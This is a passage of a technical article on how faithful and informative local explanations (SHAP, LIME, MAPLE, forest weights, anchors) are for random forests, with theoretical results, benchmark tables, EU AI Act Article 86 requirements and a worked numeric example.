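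Real forests can be far from additive. A forest that Bordt and von Luxburg trained on US income data relied on interactions among many features at once. They extend SHAP by adding separate values for pairs, triples and larger groups of features until the explanation describes the model completely. With ten features, a complete explanation has 1,023 values. The larger interactions are also hard to estimate. In a test with up to a million samples, Bordt and von Luxburg could measure an interaction among three features precisely, but could only detect that an interaction among seven features existed.

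*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) scores groups of features instead of single ones. It proves that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that group scores can succeed. The depth of a forest's trees also matters. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP can be informative about shallow trees but not about trees of unrestricted depth.

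## Can an explanation of one prediction reveal how a complex model behaves?

Günther and colleagues started from a conjecture: if a model has useful explanations for all of its predictions, it must already be simple. To prove a version of this, they first had to define "useful". Their definition depends on what an explanation lets someone rule out. Let F be the set of models we consider possible beforehand, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of cuts. Once we know the prediction at an input x, and then its explanation, two smaller sets remain:

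F_predict = the models in F that make this prediction at x

F_explain = the models in F_predict that also have this explanation at x

An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one model. This is a very weak requirement, so an explanation counts as informative only if F_explain is less complex than F_predict.

They measure complexity by how well a set of models can fit pure noise. Draw n random inputs and toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Then find the model in the set whose outputs match the labels best, scoring each model by the average of label times output. The average of the best score over many draws is the Rademacher complexity of the set. Suppose n is 2 and all outputs lie between −1 and 1:

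- A set containing a single model has a complexity of 0, because the model's hits and misses cancel on average.
- The set of all constant models has a complexity of 1/2. Half the time the two labels agree and a constant fits them perfectly, and otherwise the best score is 0.
- The set of trees with one cut has a complexity of 1, since one cut can always separate two inputs.

An "explanation" that simply repeats the prediction is an awkward case for tests of faithfulness, because it depends on the model, is specific to the input and is never wrong. It fails under this definition because it is the same for every model in F_predict, so it rules none of them out. The flat explanation that Plumb and colleagues warned about, with zero slopes and the prediction as its constant, fails for the same reason. So does any explanation computed without using the model, such as naming the input's largest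 feature value.

### Why gradients and SHAP values fail for deep trees

A decision tree's slope is zero at nearly every input, so a zero slope at x rules out only trees with a split exactly there. Günther and colleagues prove that the slope is uninformative even for trees with only three levels of splits.

Smooth models have more interesting slopes, but the set of all differentiable functions includes ones that bend arbitrarily sharply. You can give the function that best fits the random labels any slope at x by changing it only in a region around x too small to contain any of the n random inputs. The functions with the right slope therefore fit noise as well as the others do. Limiting how steep the functions can be doesn't help, because their slopes can still change abruptly.

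The SHAP values for one prediction need not reveal how a model behaves elsewhere, even though SHAP averages predictions over the whole range of the data. The interventional SHAP values at an input x depend only on the average prediction and on the predictions at inputs that share at least one feature value with x. A tree with unlimited cuts can put each of the n random inputs in its own leaf, small enough to exclude every input that shares a feature value with x. The tree can then fit any labels at those n inputs and still have the required SHAP values at x.

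SHAP software usually estimates the averages from a limited set of background points. With the six training points of the running example as background, the values of −0.61 and +0.28 depend on the forest's predictions at just 18 inputs: the query, the six training points, and 11 mixtures that take one feature from the query and the other from a training point. A tree with enough cuts could match the forest at those 18 inputs, and so get the same SHAP values, while predicting anything elsewhere.

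The theorem concerns single trees, but it also covers forests because a tree with enough cuts can reproduce any forest. It extends to additive models built from deep trees as well. In those models, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution, but only at the one input being explained.

Ribeiro and colleagues later proposed another kind of explanation, called an anchor, which consists of a rule describing a box around the input and the rule's precision. Precision is the share of inputs in the box that get the same decision as the original input. If a bank approved every application for which the running example's forest predicts more than 20, the rule "x1 above 3" would have a precision of 1 at the query, and the rule "x2 at most 5" would have a precision of 2/3.

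A rule with a precision of 1 is informative however complex the model is, because the model makes the same prediction throughout the region the rule covers. If precision is below 1, the rule is uninformative for unrestricted trees, because a tree can place the exceptions in tiny leaves around whichever inputs are drawn.

A counterfactual is an altered input that gets a different decision. It is likewise informative about deep trees only if it is the nearest such input, because then no smaller change would alter the decision. Most software searches for a close counterfactual without proving that it is the closest, so in practice people get uninformative ones.

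### Two ways to restore information

Explanations can become informative when the set of possible models is limited. A tree with at most K levels of cuts has at most 2ᴷ leaves. If the random labels are so irregular that a tree needs all its leaves to fit them, it has none left to adjust its predictions elsewhere. Its average prediction then falls within a narrow range, which can exclude the average that the SHAP values imply. SHAP values are therefore informative about trees of limited depth, and so are anchors with a precision below 1. Gradients become informative about smooth models if both the slopes and the rate at which they change are limited.

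The running example shows how such a limit works. Suppose we know that the forest's prediction is constant within each of its six cells, and where the cells' borders are. The SHAP values add up to −0.33 and the prediction is 22, so the average prediction is 22.33 and the predictions for the other five cells must add up to 112. If we learn four of those predictions, we can work out the fifth.

An explanation can instead come with a guarantee. A developer could certify, for example, that the slopes change by no more than a stated amount within a stated distance of the input. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients with this guarantee are informative even about functions whose slopes could otherwise change abruptly.

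Their test determines only whether an explanation is informative, and they leave measuring how informative it is to future work. SHAP values pass the test for trees with 20 levels of cuts, but the proof needs at least a million random inputs before the difference appears. Such an explanation could therefore pass and still be almost useless to a reader.

### How many cases does an auditor need?

A company might also make up its explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider a company that screens job applications and wants its decisions to look fair. An auditor, such as a regulator or a group of applicants pooling what they were told, sees the input, decision and explanation for a random sample of cases, but can't examine the model.

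In this framework, an explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple rule meant to match the model's decisions there. LIME and anchors roughly fit this description, but SHAP provides neither a region nor a rule. An explanation counts as bad if its rule is wrong for at least a share γ of the cases in its region, and the auditor wants to estimate how many explanations are bad.

To check a rule, the auditor needs other cases from the same region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore define locality, λ, as the smallest share of the data that any explanation's region contains. They give an auditing method that, leaving out constants and logarithms, needs at most about

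1/ε₂² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²)

cases, where ε₁ is the tolerated relative error in γ and ε₂ is the tolerated error in the estimated share of bad explanations. If λ is 1% and both γ and ε₁ are 0.1, the second term is already a million.

They also prove that no method can do much better in general. For any auditing method and almost any distribution of the data, there is a model with explanations that the auditor will misjudge at least a third of the time, unless the number of cases grows nearly in proportion to 1/λ. The auditor can't get around this by combining weak evidence about many explanations, because in their construction a handful of cases from a region provides no evidence at all. The proof uses the simplest possible explanations, in which each region is a box with a single decision.

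The number of features matters because accurate regions can become extremely small. In their example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, a third on each. The model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite decision on the other two. Suppose we explain a decision on the outer sphere with a linear rule that applies within some distance of the input. Then either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the region, or the region contains at most

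3¹⁻ᵈ

of the data. That is one case in three for two features, about one in 20,000 for ten and one in 69 trillion for 30.

The spheres are close together and were chosen to be difficult, so the example doesn't show how small the regions are for an ordinary table. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect anchors to be auditable on tables with few features. Where auditing fails, they recommend giving an independent auditor more access to the model. This would be technically easy with a forest, since its file contains every cut, but the company may not want to share the file.

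### Applying the test to forest weights

Neither paper considers forest weights, but the same reasoning applies to them. In the running example, suppose we move every cut at x1 = 3 to 3.9 and every cut at x1 = 7 to 6.1. The cuts still fall between the same training points, so each leaf holds the same points. The weights at the query (5, 4) and at the six training points don't change either. But at (6.5, 4) the original forest predicts 22 and the altered one predicts 33.33. The same weights at the query are exact for both forests, so we can't tell from them whether raising x1 by 1.5 would leave the prediction unchanged or add 11.33.

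An outsider also cannot verify the weights by checking that the weighted outcomes add up to the prediction. Point D's outcome is 22, the same as the prediction, so a company could claim that D has all the weight and the sum would still be correct.

The weights do give some information about nearby inputs to a reader who trusts them and knows where the training points lie. If a training point shares a leaf with the query, the whole box between them lies in that leaf, as in Lin and Jeon's argument about potential neighbours. The tree therefore makes the same prediction throughout the box. It follows that for any other input x′,

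share of trees that predict the same at x′ as at the query ≥ total weight of the training points whose box with the query contains x′

For instance, (4.5, 3.5) lies in both the query's box with C and its box with A. C and A have a total weight of 2/3, so at least two thirds of the trees must make the same prediction there as at the query. Since the outcomes range from 10 to 40, the forest's prediction can differ from 22 by at most a third of 30, or 10. In fact, it is also 22. The point (6.5, 4) lies only in the box with E, which has a weight of 1/6, so the limit there is 25, too large to be useful. In a real forest, with many features and the weight spread over hundreds of points, few boxes will contain any given x′, so the guarantee will usually be weak.

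Publishing the query's leaf in each tree would add much more. In the running example the three leaves are:

- Tree 1: x1 from 3 to 7
- Tree 2: x1 up to 7 and x2 up to 5
- Tree 3: x1 above 3 and x2 up to 5

Wherever all three overlap, the prediction is exactly 22. This guarantee passes Günther and colleagues' test and distinguishes the original forest from the altered one. Outside the overlap, a reader can see which trees keep their predictions but not what the other trees predict. With 500 trees, the overlap may be too small to contain anyone else's case, which is the same locality problem as before.

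The weights at every possible input, combined with the training outcomes, determine every prediction the forest can make. Publishing all these weights takes a table of six cells for the running example. For a large forest, it amounts to publishing the model along with its training outcomes.

### What the test leaves out

The negative results assume that almost any tree is possible. Under that assumption, even knowing the model's exact predictions at a million other inputs would not help anyone predict its output at a new input, because a deep enough tree could match all those predictions and still assign any label to the new input. In practice, people do learn about models from examples, because they expect a model trained on real data to treat similar inputs alike most of the time. Günther and colleagues accept that the result depends on prior knowledge and want the developer to state and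 justify that knowledge, which seems right when the reader has reason to distrust the developer.

Measuring information by the ability to fit noise is also a problem, because Rademacher complexity lets us pick the best model after seeing the random inputs, whereas a bank's model is already fixed when the next applicant arrives. If a rule has a precision of 95%, a random new applicant who satisfies it has a 95% chance of getting the same decision, however deep the trees are. That is useful to know, but by this measure it is no information. Günther and colleagues' claim that local explanations of black boxes don't provide "any tangible information whatsoever" therefore overstates what they proved, at least for anchors.

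People also want explanations for other reasons. A rejected applicant who learns that the bank recorded the wrong income can contest the decision without learning anything about how the model treats other people. Günther and colleagues anticipate a version of this objection and reply that one can hardly judge an explanation in isolation, because every method that produces one examines the model's behaviour at other inputs. This is a good reason to test the methods more broadly, but the applicant could still use the explanation.

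### What Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires

Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanations could be appropriate under the European Union's AI Act, particularly Article 86. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the article gives a person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer (the organisation using the system) of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

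The right covers only decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, except the critical infrastructure systems in point 2. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can make exceptions, and the article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

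Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, doesn't list the article among the exceptions to that date. However, the same regulation postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how much anyone can use the right before then. Systems already in use by that date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

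The article doesn't prescribe a method or require that the explanation let anyone predict the model's other decisions. An explanation could therefore satisfy the law by correctly giving the main elements of the decision, even if it fails the test of informativeness. An explanation that passes the test could still fall short legally, because even a complete description of a bank's forest would leave out the forest's role in the procedure, such as whether a loan officer reviews the prediction and can overrule it.

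## Which explanations do better in direct tests?

In 2018, Plumb and colleagues compared MAPLE, which takes its neighbourhoods from a forest, with LIME on eight public datasets. They ran 25 trials on each dataset and measured local fidelity at nearby inputs, which they created by adding noise with a spread of 0.1 to each feature.

The first comparison tested explanations of MAPLE's own predictions. On Autompgs, a dataset on car fuel consumption, the typical error was 0.042 for MAPLE's own slopes and 0.178 for LIME. On Music, the errors were almost equal, at 0.181 and 0.189.

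This comparison strongly favours MAPLE, because its slopes are exact until the weights change, while LIME has to estimate its slopes from artificial points. The near tie on Music is therefore a poor result for MAPLE, and it means that MAPLE's planes at neighbouring inputs must differ a lot.

The second comparison was fairer because Plumb and colleagues used both methods to explain a support vector model, which doesn't use trees. MAPLE had the lower error on every dataset except Crimes, where the difference wasn't statistically significant.

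The result depended on the size of the neighbourhood. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 0.1, MAPLE was significantly better on four datasets, and LIME was significantly better on Communities, Crimes and Music, the three with the most features. Plumb and colleagues consider 0.25 unreasonably large for a local explanation in high dimensions. Their objection is reasonable, since that much noise on each of 100 features moves a point about 2.5 standard deviations in total. But noise of 0.1 still moves it one standard deviation, and the data provide no basis for choosing between the two distances.

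Neither comparison tests explanations of an ordinary forest's predictions. A linear explanation suits MAPLE's predictions, which slope within each cell, much better than an ordinary forest's, which are constant within each cell and jump at the boundaries.

### Tests on random forests

Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek (2023), in *BELLA*, did explain ordinary forests. They trained forests of 100 trees on 12 regression datasets and compared LIME, SHAP and MAPLE with BELLA, their own method. BELLA fits a linear model with few features to the predictions at real data points around the input. It tries larger and larger neighbourhoods, up to the whole training set, and keeps the one with the highest score, where the score rewards both a good fit and a large number of points. These are the typical errors on five of the datasets, in the units of each outcome:

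| Dataset | LIME | MAPLE | BELLA | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG | 1.57 | 0.95 | 1.52 | 0 |
| Bike | 338.50 | 61.23 | 228.14 | 0 |
| Concrete | 5.78 | 2.22 | 5.11 | 0 |
| Superconductivity | 30.68 | 0.96 | 15.52 | 0 |
| Wind | 1.40 | 0.70 | 1.17 | 0 |

Radulovic and colleagues found that MAPLE had a lower error than LIME on all 12 datasets. This comparison is the closest to a direct test of forest-derived neighbourhoods against LIME on a forest, but it is weak evidence because they measured the error only at the input being explained. SHAP's error is always zero at that input, and a flat explanation that repeated the forest's prediction everywhere would also have zero error. LIME was also limited to as few features as BELLA, about 13 of the 81 on Superconductivity, while MAPLE used all 81.

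MAPLE did worst on another of Radulovic and colleagues' measures, how similar an input's explanation is to those of its five nearest neighbours. For a neural network, the average similarity was 0.66 for MAPLE, 0.69 for SHAP, 0.75 for LIME and 0.85 for BELLA, where 1 means identical explanations. They report much the same results for forests.

Shrestha and colleagues measured LIME's error around the input for forests of 200 trees, but didn't include SHAP or MAPLE. LIME's error didn't fall steadily as the neighbourhood shrank. On the liver data, it was 0.187 at the default kernel width, 0.104 at a width of 1 and 0.257 at a width of 0.3. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) similarly found that, on a small artificial dataset, LIME imitated the model significantly worse close to the input than over a wide area. The paper attributes this to globally important features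 hiding the effect of locally important ones. With a very narrow kernel, LIME can stop giving any explanation. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel (2022) used a width of 0.1 to explain a forest trained on wine data, and every coefficient was zero.

A newer method, Local MDI+ (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025), scores features using the forest's own cuts. A tree's predictions equal those of a linear regression with one column per cut. The column is positive for points on one side of the cut, negative for points on the other side and zero for points that never reach it. Local MDI+ adds the original features as further columns, refits the regression to the training outcomes with a penalty on large coefficients, and adds up each feature's contributions for the input in question.

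They compared this method with LIME, TreeSHAP and an older method, Local MDI, which adds up how much each feature's cuts reduce the spread of the outcomes along the input's path. For each data point, they kept only the features with the highest scores, replaced the rest by their averages, trained a new forest on the altered data and measured how well it predicted. The average ranks over 12 datasets, where 1 is best, were:

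| Method | Top 10% of features kept | Top 40% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Local MDI+ | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| LIME | 2.17 | 2.33 |
| TreeSHAP | 2.83 | 3.08 |
| Local MDI | 3.75 | 3.50 |

LIME did better than TreeSHAP in this test, even though TreeSHAP uses the trees and LIME doesn't. But methods score well on the test by finding features that predict the outcome, which may not be the features the original forest used. Local MDI+ is well suited to the test because it refits its regression to the outcomes, but this refitting also means its scores no longer add up to the forest's prediction.

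Liang and colleagues also simulated data in which they knew which features affected the outcome. One simulation had 250 points and 100 features, six of which mattered. When those six were strongly correlated with other features, only Local MDI+ avoided ranking unrelated noise features above them. LIME, TreeSHAP and Local MDI all made this mistake. Noise made up 90% of the variation in the outcome, so the forest itself probably relied on noise features, although the explanations could also be at fault. If the forest did rely on them, an explanation that showed this would have been faithful to the forest but done badly in the test.

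The same problem affects *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (2025). In its simulations, the outcome depended on known combinations of features. TreeSHAP failed to find the combinations that mattered at the test point, while a new method based on the forest's paths found them. The paper acknowledges that the true combinations need not match what SHAP values measure, which is each feature's contribution to the prediction.

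Nobody seems to have published a test that compares a forest's own weights with LIME and SHAP as explanations of that forest. MAPLE comes closest, but it explains another model by growing a new forest on that model's predictions and using the new forest's weights. Other recent work on forests makes different comparisons. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), for instance, compares single trees, extracted rules and a linear regression as stand-ins for a whole forest. The evidence on the weights themselves comes from tests of changes to the training data, such as AXIL's, and those tests used boosted trees rather than random forests.

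### What faithfulness scores reward

Many tests score an explanation by removing features and measuring how much the prediction changes. The result depends on what replaces the removed feature. In the running example, the average x1 in the training data is 5, the same as the query's x1, so replacing x1 with its average does not change the prediction. The average x2 is 5.17, so replacing x2 moves the query past the cut at 5 and lowers the prediction from 22 to 21.33. An explanation that ranks x2 above x1 would therefore score better, although the prediction varies by 21 along x1 and by only 0.67 along x2.

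If we instead average the prediction over the training values of the removed feature, removing x1 changes the prediction by 0.56 and removing x2 changes it by 0.33, so x1 now ranks first.

In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) use a version of the second approach, which they call faithfulness. As written, their formula correlates the features' signed scores with the absolute changes in the prediction when each feature is removed. SHAP's values of −0.61 and +0.28 at the query would therefore get −1, the worst possible result, although the same values without their signs would get +1, the best.

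Liu and colleagues computed five scores for the same explanations of the same model, a single decision tree. They simulated its data to resemble a real dataset on wine quality, so that they knew exactly how the features were related. Higher is better except in the last row:

| Score | Random numbers | SHAP | LIME | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | −0.007 | 0.534 | 0.368 | 0.034 |
| Monotonicity | 0.529 | 0.549 | 0.547 | 0.520 |
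| Remove and retrain | 0.698 | 0.780 | 0.738 | 0.818 |
| Correlation with true Shapley values | 0.004 | 0.825 | 0.745 | 0.685 |
| Infidelity | 0.353 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.234 |

MAPLE is hardly better than random numbers on faithfulness but better than SHAP and LIME on retraining. The pattern was the same on simulated forest fire data, where MAPLE scored 0.080 on faithfulness, against SHAP's 0.571, but did best on retraining. Its low faithfulness may come from the large jumps in the single tree's predictions, since MAPLE scored 0.478 on faithfulness when the model was a neural network trained on other simulated data.

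Each of the other scores has its own problem:

- Monotonicity adds the features in order of importance and checks whether the changes in the prediction are ordered too. It barely separates the methods from random numbers.
- Retraining avoids asking the model about unrealistic inputs, but the retrained model can make up for a missing feature with a related one. If a forest used only floor area to predict rent, and number of rooms were almost as informative, removing floor area and retraining would cost little accuracy. Floor area would then seem unimportant, although it was the only feature the forest used. Liu and colleagues warn that retraining may mislead when features are highly correlated.
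- The correlation with true Shapley values tests how well a method approximates SHAP, so it can't be used to decide whether SHAP is the right explanation.
- Infidelity adds noise to the features, multiplies each change by the feature's score, and compares the total with the actual change in the prediction. It treats the scores as slopes, which SHAP values are not. If the noise is too small to cross any cut in a forest, an explanation with every score at zero is perfect.

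*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that infidelity and two other common scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can rank the same two explanations differently. Comprehensiveness is how far the prediction falls when the chosen features are removed, and sufficiency is how far it falls when only those features are kept. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x1 or x2 is 1, and both are 1. An explanation that names only x1 has perfect sufficiency, because x1 alone keeps the output at 1, but the worst possible comprehensiveness, because x2 keeps the output at 1 after x1 is removed.

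*XAI-Units* (2025) notes that the usual scores give only a rough idea of how methods compare when the correct explanation is unknown. Researchers can test methods on a model with a known correct explanation, but someone still has to decide what counts as correct. *OpenXAI* (2022) treats the coefficients of a logistic regression as the correct explanation, and LIME does far better than SHAP by that standard. On one measure with German credit data, LIME scored 0.977 and SHAP 0.505.

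This is weak evidence about SHAP's quality. For example, in the linear model 3x1 + x2, where both features average zero, x1 has the larger coefficient (3 against 1). But for an input where x1 is 0.1 and x2 is 2, x2 has the larger SHAP value (2 against 0.3). Both rankings are correct. The coefficients measure the effect of changing a feature by one unit, while the SHAP values measure how far each feature moved this prediction from the average.

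Stability scores can be misleading too, because an explanation that never changes is perfectly stable. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that the near-perfect stability of many LIME variants often comes from an inflexible surrogate. BELLA, for example, had a similarity score of 0.99 on the Wind data, but its neighbourhood for every prediction was the whole training set, so its explanations were hardly local.

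### How much the methods disagree

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites Krishna and colleagues, who compared six explanation methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They called this the disagreement problem.

LIME and SHAP agree more on some datasets. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) compared explanations of tree-based models on German credit data and found that six of LIME's ten most important features were also in SHAP's top ten. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP had the same top ten features, but only seven of them had the same rank in both.

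The choice of method may also matter less than the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on sets of models with nearly equal accuracy, using a rank-based faithfulness score on which random explanations get about 0. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on California housing data, but they scored only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality data. In a benchmark on artificial tables, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) likewise found that no method was best in every setting.

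Explanations can also differ when the method stays the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) ran LIME twice on the same predictions and found a median rank correlation of 0.944 between the runs. Rerunning LIME still changed the ranking more than sorting one feature's values into bins did, at least when LIME used the same artificial points before and after the binning. For SHAP, the bigger differences come from the model. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) trained each type of model with 20 random seeds and compared the five features with the highest SHAP values overall. The overlap (features on both lists divided by features on either) averaged 0.76 between two random forests and 0.44 between different types of model. An overlap of 0.44 is about the same as sharing three features out of five. Some of this disagreement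 is legitimate, since the models may really use different features.

Agreement between explanations doesn't prove that they are faithful either. LIME and SHAP give nearly the same scores in the running example, but both could mislead a reader about x1.

### The running example side by side

The table below applies the three senses of faithfulness to the query (5, 4). The test for the predicted number is whether one can recover the forest's 22 from the explanation. The test for the response to inputs is to raise x1 to 6 and then to 8. The test for the response to training data is to raise point C's outcome from 20 to 23 and then to 32, and regrow the forest with the same random choices. A dash means the explanation can't be used to find the answer.

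| Explanation | Predicted number | x1 raised to 6 | x1 raised to 8 | C's outcome raised to 23 | C's outcome raised to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | 22 | 22 | 33.3 | 23.5 | 36 |
| Forest weights (C 1/2; A, D, E 1/6 each) | 22 | – | – | 23.5 | 28 |
| Overlap of the query's leaves (22 if x1 is from 3 to 7 and x2 at most 5) | 22 | 22 | – | – | – |
| SILO, or MAPLE with both features (slopes 4.33 and −1.84) | 22.9 | 27.3 | 35.9 | – | – |
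| The same regression fitted to the forest's predictions (2.92 and −1.28) | 22.8 | 25.7 | 31.5 | – | – |
| Forest guided smoother (4.19 and −1.68) | 22.8 | 27.0 | 35.4 | – | – |
| LIME, default settings (−0.67 and +0.33) | 21.9 | 22.6 | 22.6 | – | – |
| SHAP (−0.61 and +0.28) | 22 | – | – | – | – |

When x1 rises to 6, LIME is off by 0.6, while the three explanations with slopes are off by 3.7 to 5.3. When x1 rises to 8, LIME is off by 10.7 and the other three by 1.8 to 2.6. LIME would therefore rank above all three in a fidelity test with small steps and below them in one with large steps. A flat explanation that always predicts 22 would do better than all four in the test with small steps.
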